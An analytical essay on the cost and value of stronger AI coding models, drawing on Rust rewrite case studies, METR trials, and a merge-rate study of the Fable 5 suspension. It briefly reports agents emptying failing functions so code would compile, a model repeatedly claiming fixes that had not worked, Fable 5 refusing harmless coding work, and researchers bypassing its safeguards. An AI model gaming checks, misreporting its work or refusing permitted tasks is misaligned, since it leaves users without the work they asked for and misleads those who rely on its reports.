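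The theory also often understates the work of checking. It assumes that one check catches any failure and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. An engineer who reads every line of a pull request saves less time, since a longer chain usually produces more code. The paper points out that a chain is still worthwhile if each extra step adds less checking time than doing that step separately would take. Buyers face a more serious problem because they can't tell from a benchmark where their team's next threshold lies. Upgrading in the hope of reaching it may mean paying for several models that make little difference.

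### The price of an accepted change

A stronger model can also be worth using on a single short task because it can save an engineer's attention. *Use the most powerful model you can afford* makes this case after its writer spent 20 minutes on a bug that GPT-5.6 Terra kept failing to fix and Sol diagnosed in one turn. It concedes that cheaper models make sense for companies that pay for every token at scale.

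Let m be the model's price for one attempt, c the cost of the time an engineer spends checking it, and q the chance that the attempt is good enough to accept. An engineer who retries until something passes makes 1/q attempts on average, so

cost per accepted change = (m + c) / q

A stronger model raises m and q together. Writing s for the stronger model and w for the weaker one, the two cost the same when

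c = (q_w m_s − q_s m_w) / (q_s − q_w)

and the stronger model is cheaper whenever checking costs more than that.

Amazon (2026) provides figures for the formula. It tested Ergo, its new open-weight model, on coding tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo passed 65.4% of them at an average of $1.41 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Amazon's cloud division says Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). At that ratio, Opus would cost about $14.10 per attempt.

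Opus 5.5 is then the better buy if checking one attempt costs more than about 2.9 times the price of an Opus attempt, or roughly $40. At $100 an hour, that is 24 minutes of an engineer's time. If an attempt cost $5 with Opus and 50 cents with Ergo, the two would break even at between eight and nine minutes of checking.

| Time to check one attempt | Cost per accepted change, Ergo | Cost per accepted change, Opus 5.5 |
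|---|---|---|
| None (automated tests decide) | $2 | $17 |
| 10 minutes | $28 | $36 |
| 24 minutes | $63 | $63 |
| 60 minutes | $155 | $134 |

Even when the engineer's time is very expensive, Opus's advantage is limited to about 30%. When checking costs far more than tokens, the number of accepted changes per hour of checking is proportional to the pass rate, and Opus's 85.3% is 30% higher than the other model's 65.4%. Useful work then rises in proportion to model quality, if quality means the pass rate on the engineer's own tasks and the engineer does nothing but check.

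Engineers sometimes repair a failed attempt by hand instead of discarding it. Each task then needs one check with either model, so checking time doesn't affect the comparison. Opus costs $12.69 more per attempt but fails 19.9 fewer tasks in every hundred, so it is cheaper overall whenever a repair costs more than about $64, which is equivalent to 38 minutes of an engineer's time.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Amazon also published pass rates for others, and if an attempt cost the same on all of them, the break-even points would differ widely.

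| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Checking time above which Opus is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2% | 71.3% | Never |
| Amazon's own coding tasks | 65.4% | 85.3% | 24 minutes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2% | 65.2% | 18 minutes |
| Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5% | 60.1% | 3 minutes |

Attempts at very long tasks surely cost more than $14, which would raise the last break-even point, though they also take longer to check. Ergo, the cheap model, would need about five attempts for each success on those tasks, while Opus would need fewer than two. This fits the compounding argument, since Ergo matches Opus on one coding benchmark and is far behind on the longest tasks. But paying more doesn't guarantee a higher pass rate. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, passed 78.7% of Amazon's coding tasks, fewer than Opus 5.5.

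The price gap also varies. In Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, a developer ran the same podcast transcript once through each model and paid $0.21 to $0.35 for Ergo and $1.04 for Opus 5.5, a gap of three to five times rather than ten. The task wasn't coding. At that gap and Amazon's pass rates, Opus would be cheaper once checking cost 1.9 to 2.4 times its price. Rossi's *What LLM should you use for AI coding?* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that favours the cheap model, that many open models are 80% as accurate as the leading ones at a tenth of the cost. By that rule, checking would have to cost 3.5 times the stronger model's price before the stronger model was cheaper.

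These estimates leave out waiting time. Ergo took 14.3 minutes per task, and according to Amazon, Opus 5.5 took about 3.5 times as long, or roughly 50 minutes. If an engineer sat idle while the model worked, the break-even point would rise from 24 minutes of checking to more than two hours. Rossi quotes Jamie Turner, the founder of the software company Convex, who would rather have code that is 80% correct in two seconds than 95% correct in two minutes. An engineer who runs several agents at once loses much less time by waiting.

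### Failures that repeat and failures that come late

In practice, a model that fails a task tends to fail it again, but the formula treats each retry as independent. It therefore predicts that a model that passes 65% of the time needs only about one and a half attempts per success. In METR's data, where agents attempted the same tasks several times, 83% of the sets of runs were either all successes or all failures. Zhao notes that independent runs would have produced about 60%.

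At the extreme, Ergo would always pass the same 65 tasks in a hundred and fail the other 35, however often the engineer retried. The formula assumes that enough retries turn every failure into a success, so it would make the cheap model look much better than it is. It would also make Opus look better than it is, but on only 15 tasks.

Some attempts pass the check but turn out to be wrong later. If a share d of accepted changes turn out to be wrong, and each costs L to fix, the cost per accepted change becomes (m + c)/q + dL. Suppose L is $2,000, about 20 hours of work, and Ergo's accepted changes have one more such failure per hundred than Opus's. That adds $20 to Ergo's cost per accepted change, more than twice the $8 Ergo saves when checking takes ten minutes.

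Nobody has published late-failure rates for these two models, but on Amazon's Code Quality test, which grades code against a list of criteria, Ergo scores 32.1 and Opus 5.5 scores 49.6. Both scores are well below the models' pass rates, which suggests that much of the code that passes has faults the tests don't catch. If lower quality leads to more late problems, the break-even table understates the case for the stronger model. Careful review could reduce the difference but would add checking time.

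### Trying the cheap model first

An engineer doesn't have to choose one model for everything, and routing tasks between the two can beat using either alone.

The simplest version, which Rockowitz recommends, tries the cheap model first and passes its failures on. Ergo attempts every task, at $1.41 each, and Opus 5.5 attempts the 34.6% that Ergo fails. If Opus can do every task that Ergo can, this matches the 85.3% success rate of using Opus alone and cuts the average model bill from $14.10 per task to $6.29. The drawback is an extra check for each task Ergo fails. If automated tests can do the checking, trying Ergo first cuts the bill by more than half. If an engineer has to do it at $100 an hour, sending everything straight to Opus becomes cheaper once each check takes more than about 13.5 minutes.

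A router that could identify in advance which tasks Ergo would fail could skip the extra checks and would cost about $5.80 per task, but real routers can only predict failures. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking-benchmark experiment that adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one version, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The costs leave out developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a team without thorough tests would have to build.

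Engineers who route tasks between models don't need the strongest one for everything, but they still benefit from stronger models. The routed system sends about a third of the tasks to Opus, so it would complete more of them if Opus improved. Routing is also harder to justify when most of the work is hard. On Ultra Long Horizon, Ergo would pass four out of five tasks on to Opus, after an engineer had checked the failed attempts.

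### Altman's claim about value

In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Sam Altman writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence to the whole economy is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

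If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each additional unit of it requires multiplying resources by the same number, say ten. If each unit only doubled the model's value, a company would spend ten times as much to get twice the value, and it would soon stop. Super-exponential growth in value means the multiple itself keeps rising, perhaps from 2 to 5 and then to 12. It would eventually exceed ten, and value would then grow faster than spending.

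*Three Observations* offers no data for this. Its example is a hypothetical workforce of a thousand or a million AI agents. With plenty of human supervision, each could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. The gain in this example comes mostly from the number of copies, which depends on their price once they are good enough to do the job. That looks more like a threshold effect than value that accelerates with every improvement.

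Compounding errors also don't support Altman's claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence. If each unit of intelligence halves the error rate, and steps are independent, each unit doubles the length of job an agent can finish. If a job's value is proportional to its length, value then grows exponentially. Super-exponential growth would require error rates that fall by ever larger factors, or long jobs that are worth more than the sum of their parts. The second condition is plausible for some software, since half of a database migration is worth nothing, but it can't hold for every job.

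To test the claim, researchers would need at least three models equally spaced on a scale of intelligence, because two models give only one ratio, which could fit either exponential or faster-than-exponential growth. Benchmark points have no fixed unit, so stretching or squeezing parts of the scale can make the same rise in value look faster or slower than exponential. Altman's own definition avoids this problem by measuring intelligence in resources. For software, researchers would ask whether each tenfold increase in the resources behind a model multiplies engineers' useful work by more than the previous one did. They would need the companies' training costs, which are mostly secret, and would have to separate the effect of resources from the effects of better training methods and falling prices.

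Researchers would also need to track what engineers do with each model over months, because a short trial on a fixed list of tasks could not detect accelerating value even if it existed. The pass rate on a fixed list can't go above 100%, so once a model is close to that, any further gain has to come from jobs that engineers had not previously thought worth giving to a model.

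## What practitioners say needs the strongest models

People who argue for the strongest models often cite a job that one of them finished. That doesn't show the job needed a strong model unless someone also tried a weaker one on it, and few people do that once the job is done. The best-known examples from 2026 also come from employees of companies that sell AI coding tools.

### Two rewrites in Rust

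Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote it in Zig. Programmers release memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

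Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the first draft worked. Sumner then had Claude fix about 16,000 compiler errors and, after that, every failure in Bun's test suite, which runs more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in.

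Fable 5 needed supervision. Two minutes into the full run, agents were undoing each other's work because they all ran Git commands in the same folder. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents emptied the functions that contained errors. Each time, he changed the instructions rather than repairing the code himself.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He compares Fable 5 with engineers working by hand, so his account can't show whether an older model would also have succeeded.

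Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Bun's other users waited longer. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, the developer Tom Lockwood (2026) pointed out that by 27 July Bun had gone 11 weeks without a finished release, its first gap of more than a month since 2022. Open pull requests from Bun's bot had nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood also thinks the $165,000 leaves out the cost of running the tests.

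GitHub's rewrite was larger and slower. In about three and a half months, its engineers replaced the TypeScript harness that its Copilot assistant runs on with more than 800,000 lines of Rust, most of it written by coding agents. Stephen Toub (2026), who led the project, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The project took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, according to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*.

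GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programming languages. No human read all 800,000 lines. According to Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, the team replaced the old harness piece by piece through 128 pull requests and ran the existing tests against the new code throughout. Downie quotes Toub's conclusion that "agents made an entire category of project feasible", but this claim is about agents in general and could be true even if a mid-priced model would have been enough.

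In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a newsletter article for software engineers, Gergely suggests saving money on such projects by planning with the most expensive model and leaving the coding and reviewing to cheaper ones, but gives no example. On a much smaller scale, a developer who writes as threddyrex used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, to port a server for the network behind Bluesky from C# to Rust. The developer listed 12 to 15 things the old server could do and had the agent reproduce them one at a time, easiest first, and the port turned out well.

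### One job, several models

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, has asked successive models in the Claude 4 series to write a C compiler from scratch that could build Linux. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In early 2026, 16 agents running Opus 4.6 took two weeks and just under $20,000 to write a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three processor families and could also build several well-known databases.

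This is good evidence of a threshold. Opus 4.5's compiler already did well on the test suites, so a benchmark based on them might have shown just a modest improvement with Opus 4.6, even though only Opus 4.6's compiler could build real software.

But part of the improvement may have come from Carlini's harness. When the agents started on Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them working again by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler, so the agents could tell which files were causing trouble. He doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 ever had this help.

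Opus 4.6 had its own limits. To start on some processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so the agents used GCC for that step. Even with all its optimisations off, GCC produces more efficient programs than Claude's compiler does. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. The compiler was also an experiment, not a tool meant for use, so it shows what a model can do more than how much useful work it adds. According to Willison, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also said that design matters more when AI automates the writing of code.

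*Use the most powerful model you can afford* describes a much smaller job, fixing a file-upload bug. GPT-5.6 Terra changed the code over six or seven turns, each time reporting that it had fixed the problem. The cause was a setting at the company that hosted the files, and the more expensive Sol found it in one turn. But the writer also changed the request, asking Sol to inspect the problem and give advice. By then, half a dozen failed repairs had suggested that the fault was outside the code. Giving Terra the same request in a new session would have been a fairer test.

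Some practitioners describe a change across all their work. Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, had crossed "an invisible capability line". He thought the models had improved only incrementally but could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems. Carlini also noticed a step up with Opus 4.5, though the next model mattered at least as much for his compiler.

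Others have noticed little or no difference. The table sets these two comparisons beside Rockowitz's Drupal plan and the game company Spawn.

| Task | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Opus 4.5 passed test suites but built no large project | Opus 4.6 built Linux |
| File-upload bug | Terra failed over six or seven turns | Sol found the cause in one |
| Spawn's product, built by agents | Opus 5.5 fell short of the autonomy its founder wanted | Fable 5 made it possible |
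| Plan for a minor Drupal improvement | Luna made one slip | Terra wrote an almost identical plan |

Three of the four accounts favour the stronger model, but people rarely write about switching models and seeing no difference, so the proportion means little. Comparing the kinds of task on each side is more useful.

### What the hard jobs have in common

A project may not need the strongest models just because it is long. The best-known projects took between 11 days and 14 weeks, but nobody asked one agent to work for weeks. Sumner gave each agent a file or a small group of errors, GitHub's agents replaced one component per pull request, and Carlini's project used nearly 2,000 separate sessions at about $10 each. Tests caught many of the mistakes between steps, so errors had less chance to compound than in one long run.

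Carlini's agents struggled when they could no longer divide the work. They made quick progress on hundreds of independent tests but stalled on Linux, which is effectively one enormous task, and by the end adding new features broke old ones. A cheaper model may therefore be enough for a long list of separate tasks, while a job whose parts all affect one another may need a stronger one. The Drupal plan, which was short and self-contained, also fits this pattern.

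The evidence mostly suggests that the strongest models are most useful for precisely specified tasks, although practitioners also often say that vague requests need them. A rewrite is about as precise as a request can be, because the old program shows what the new one must do. Engineer's Codex argues that this is why rewrites suit agents, and that a new product is harder because nobody can check in advance how it should feel or which features it needs. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, drew a similar lesson from the Bun port. Gergely quotes him as saying that Fable is best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

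Sumner's written guide also made the work much less vague before the agents started, and guidance like that can make up for a weaker model, as it did in Microsoft's Java upgrade. The best support for using a strong model on vague work is Breunig's habit of developing designs with Fable 5 before passing them to a cheaper model. That is one person's preference, and we don't know what the cheaper model would have designed.

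Only the file-upload bug had a cause outside the code. A stronger model could plausibly help with that kind of bug, because solving it means questioning the request itself. But strong models still miss things that neither the code nor the tests reveal. Sumner's port introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check. Zig always runs that step, but Rust omits such checks from the version users receive, so the step was missing there while the developers' version kept working.

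Stronger models should also help more where tests are weak, because each mistake the tests miss takes up an engineer's time. The file-upload bug is an example, since the engineer describing it had to retry the upload after every supposed fix. The large projects instead relied on strong tests. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and other feedback for the agents, and argues that the program checking their work must be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Gergely lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating the Bun port.

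With good tests, a cheap model can also fail and try again at little cost, unless it keeps making the same mistake. So although the large rewrites show that agents can do impressive work, they are weak evidence that the work needed the strongest model. The case for needing it is stronger for tangled jobs like the compiler and for small puzzles where a person must check each attempt. But even the newest models fall short on some real work, as Epoch found with its own staff's tasks.

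### How well people judge their own gains

Sumner's figure of a year for three engineers and Toub's of a year or two for a whole team are both estimates for projects that never took place. A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows how wrong such estimates can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

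The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown it found is a historical result. The misjudgement is still worrying, because the developers had just worked both with and without AI and wrongly thought AI had sped them up. Comparing two AI models is probably harder, since the difference between them is usually smaller than the difference between AI and no AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both included no change.

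METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

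For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 10% less with AI, and two tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours each to two. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withholds the two big tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. METR therefore treats its estimate as a likely lower bound. It thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

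A trial comparing a strong model with a weak one could have the same problem, because developers might withhold the tasks where they expected the strong model to make a difference.

### The survey of 349 workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The survey separated gains in speed from gains in value. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may have worked many times faster than by hand, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

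The median respondent in METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported a smaller gain in value. In answer to identically worded questions, respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

These answers can be roughly compared with model quality. They rose from 1.3 to 2, or 54%, in a year. Over about the same year, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from around 50 minutes to an estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14 times as long. At the low end of that estimate, 5.3 hours, it would be six times as long. If the survey is right, useful work rose a good deal, but far less than in proportion to the time horizon. Using the 12-hour estimate, each doubling of the horizon added something like 12%.

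Even that 12% probably overstates the models' contribution. Respondents had been using coding agents for only seven months on average, so many must have moved from chat or autocomplete to agents during the year, and the harnesses improved as well. The value figures also depend on how the question is asked. METR asked about the value of work in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2, a difference almost as large as the change over a year of new models.

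Several things suggest the answers are too high. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though a much larger share of its staff and their contacts did. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer.

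The Bun port also shows the difference between speed and value. Doing a year's work for three engineers in 11 days is a speed-up of nearly 70 times, assuming 250 working days a year. But Sumner says his team would never have spent that year on a rewrite. The value of the port is what Bun's users gained, which by Sumner's figures includes fixes for 128 bugs, a program about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows, and speeds 2% to 5% higher. Those are real improvements, but they are probably worth less than three years of engineering work.

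### Estimates from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic also asks its own employees how much its models help them, and publishes the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. These surveys cover heavy users and successive models, but they are small and change from model to model.

| System card | Survey behind the staff estimate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 people |
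| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 people |
| Claude Mythos, the class that includes Fable 5 | A poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat service |

Even with 20 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest. Answers to a question like this can easily range from 1.5 times to 4 times, so the two Opus surveys could produce quite different medians even if the model had not changed. The Mythos poll is large enough to reduce that problem, but its format differs, so a higher figure than in the Opus cards might reflect the format as well as the model.

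METR also suspects that Anthropic's employees are answering a question about speed. They may think of everything they did with AI last month and estimate how long it would have taken by hand, including work they would never have done by hand. This raises the estimate, probably by more with each new model, because a better model makes more such work quick enough to be worth doing. The employees are also judging their own company's product, and many presumably own shares in it.

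METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the engineers do. It would also like to ask respondents how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them.

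## What happened when developers lost Claude Fable 5

METR would like to take AI away from some engineers and see how they manage without it. In June 2026 a US government order did something close to that. It removed the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, but left weaker ones in place. Hua, a researcher at Harvard, used the order to measure how much a better model adds to developers' ordinary work. Developers merged about the same share of their pull requests with Fable 5 as without it, and five other model upgrades in 2026 made no clear difference either. This is probably the best evidence so far for the good-enough argument, but counting merges misses several ways a stronger model could help.

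### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday it received a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

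The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The order came from outside, so all developers lost the model at once, regardless of what they were working on or how well they were doing with it. Most moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

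### How Hua compared the developers

Claude Code adds a line naming the model as co-author to each commit (a saved set of edits). Some developers' pull request descriptions repeat this line, where GitHub's search can find it. Hua collected such pull requests from public projects and assumed the developer had used the named model. In 138 sampled pull requests whose commits also named a model, the two names matched 96% to 99% of the time.

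The affected group is the 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group is the 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and never named Fable 5. The groups looked similar before Fable 5 came out. In the affected group, 92.7% of pull requests were merged within seven days, compared with 91.5% for a sample of the controls, and the median developer in each group opened about 35 pull requests in two weeks.

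Hua divided the affected developers' pull requests into four phases.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | None |
| P1 | 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% |
| P2 | 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% |
| P3 | 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% |

The percentages cover only pull requests that credit Claude. The phases leave out the weekend after the suspension began and the day it ended, because a pull request opened just after a switch may contain code from the previous model.

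The analysis is a difference-in-differences comparison that fits this equation:

Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β₀P0_it + β₁P1_it + β₃P3_it + ε_it

Y is 1 if the pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days, and 0 if not. The term α_i accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, and γ_t accounts for anything that affected everyone's merge rate that day, such as a holiday. P0, P1 and P3 equal 1 for the affected group's pull requests in those phases and 0 otherwise, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The suspension, P2, has no term because it is the baseline. β₁ is therefore how much higher the affected group's merge rate was in the release days than during the suspension, after allowing for the controls' change over the same time.

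The main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃, which compares the two phases with Fable 5 to the suspension between them. β₀ is a placebo test. Nobody had Fable 5 in P0 or P2, so β₀ should be near zero if the two groups follow the same trend without it.

Comparing raw merge rates would have misleadingly put the weaker model ahead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of pull requests naming Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, Opus 4.8's lead shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9, and its interval included zero. Much of the original gap came from differences between the people using each model. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in 40,214 pull requests, that the person submitting the work had the strongest influence on whether projects merged it.

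### The effect of losing Fable 5

The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), but the interval includes zero, so the difference may be chance. The placebo estimate, which compares the groups when neither had the model, was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That interval also includes zero, but the estimate is nearly twice the size of the apparent effect of Fable 5, so gaps this large can open between the groups without the model.

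Hua repeated the calculation with other weights, samples and definitions, and the estimates for the merge rate ranged from −0.1 to +3.7 points. The interval excluded zero in only one version, which used all the developers' pull requests, weighted each developer equally, and showed a gain of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). The main estimate weights each pull request equally, so the most prolific developers influence it most, and a typical developer may have gained a little more than it shows. But one significant result among so many versions is weak evidence.

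These figures also dilute Fable 5's effect, because developers who had access still used other models for some of their work. Dividing the 1.4 points by 54 percentage points, the average rise in Fable 5's share, gives a gain of about 2.7 points for each pull request that used it (−2.6 to +8.0).

### Why most developers did not go back

Fable 5's share was only 26.9% after access returned. Developers may have found they could manage without it, but there are several other explanations.

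Anthropic at first let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 and charged extra for further use. This arrangement ended on 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, so the cap covered the whole of P3. Hua gives the end date as 7 July, but Anthropic extended the arrangement, as Willison (2026) recorded at the time. Anthropic also released Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, on 30 June.

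When Fable 5 returned, it was also more likely to refuse work. It has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous, and Anthropic strengthened them to close the gap that the Amazon researchers had found. The stronger classifiers flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead.

Some developers had already run into refusals in June. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes Rob Patro's attempt to rewrite salmon, a C++ genomics tool he maintains, in Rust. He had ported several other programs with Opus 4.6 to 4.8, mostly without trouble. Fable 5 immediately rejected his plan on safety grounds and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8.

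The refusals also weaken the comparison between the models, because Opus 4.8 did some of the work that developers gave to Fable 5. Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of tasks in its index, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points, one run in five fell back to Opus 4.8.

The 26.9% is also too low because a third of the pull requests in P3 credited Claude without naming a model. Most of those came from a single developer with a custom footer. Among the pull requests that named a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%. That is still only half its June share, but because of the cap and more refusals, it is unclear how much of the drop was developers' free choice.

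### Five model upgrades

Only 297 developers lost Fable 5, so Hua also studied a larger group who changed models by choice. For each new Opus or Sonnet release, Hua compared the pull requests each developer opened with the old model in the week before with those they opened with the new model in the week after. The main estimate covers five upgrades, 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Developers | Change in merge rate (points) |
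|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

Across the five upgrades combined, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The upgrade with the largest benchmark gain had one of the largest falls in merge rate, so there is no sign that larger benchmark gains led to more merging. The merge rate rose by 1.8 points (−0.6 to +4.3) in a sixth upgrade, from Sonnet 4.6 to 5, but too few of its developers had opened pull requests in other people's projects to meet the rule for inclusion. Counting all eight upgrades of the year changes the estimate to −0.4 points (−1.4 to +0.6).

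The newer models probably weren't worse. Developers who didn't switch also merged slightly less after the releases, by 0.7 points, and a fault in Claude Code lowered quality in the days after Opus 4.7 came out.

The number of merged pull requests per week is closer to what an employer cares about. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. In the five upgrades above, the newer model solved 8% to 29% more SWE-Bench Pro tasks than the older one. If merged pull requests had risen by the same percentages, the gain would have exceeded the top of the interval for every upgrade except Opus 4.7 to 4.8. A gain in merged pull requests proportional to the benchmark gain therefore looks unlikely, at least in the first week, though a gain of about 5% is compatible with the data.

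### How much room there was to improve

The merge rate could have risen by only about five percentage points, because the developers who switched already got about 95% of their pull requests merged in the week before an upgrade. In that week, 84% of these developers got every pull request merged.

While Fable 5 was unavailable, about 8% of the affected developers' pull requests remained unmerged after seven days. If the model in use caused all of these failures, and Fable 5 would have prevented 35% of them, as it does relative to Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, access to it would have raised the merge rate by 2.9 points. But developers used Fable 5 for only about half of the tracked pull requests when it was available, so the measured effect would be about 1.5 points. Hua measured 1.4. The suspension alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Fable 5 prevents a third of failures or none.

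The upgrades provide a stronger test. In an average that gives the most weight to the most precisely estimated upgrades, the newer models failed between a quarter and a third fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than the models they replaced. A matching fall in unmerged work would have raised the merge rate by about 1.4 points, well above the interval's upper limit of +0.2, and also above the limit of +0.9 after subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch. However, giving each developer equal weight widens that interval to ±2.5 points, which would include a 1.4-point gain. Some pull requests also remain unmerged because the developer changed plans, which no model could prevent.

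Hua also looked at outcomes with more room to rise. Developers merged about three-quarters of their pull requests within an hour, and that share changed by 0.0 points both with Fable 5 (−5.8 to +5.8) and after the five upgrades (−1.9 to +1.8). Among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request in the week before an upgrade, those who switched did 1.3 points worse than those who didn't (−6.9 to +4.3). These checks make it less likely that the ceiling hid a large effect on merging, though the second is too imprecise to rule out a gain of four points.

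### What a merge does not record

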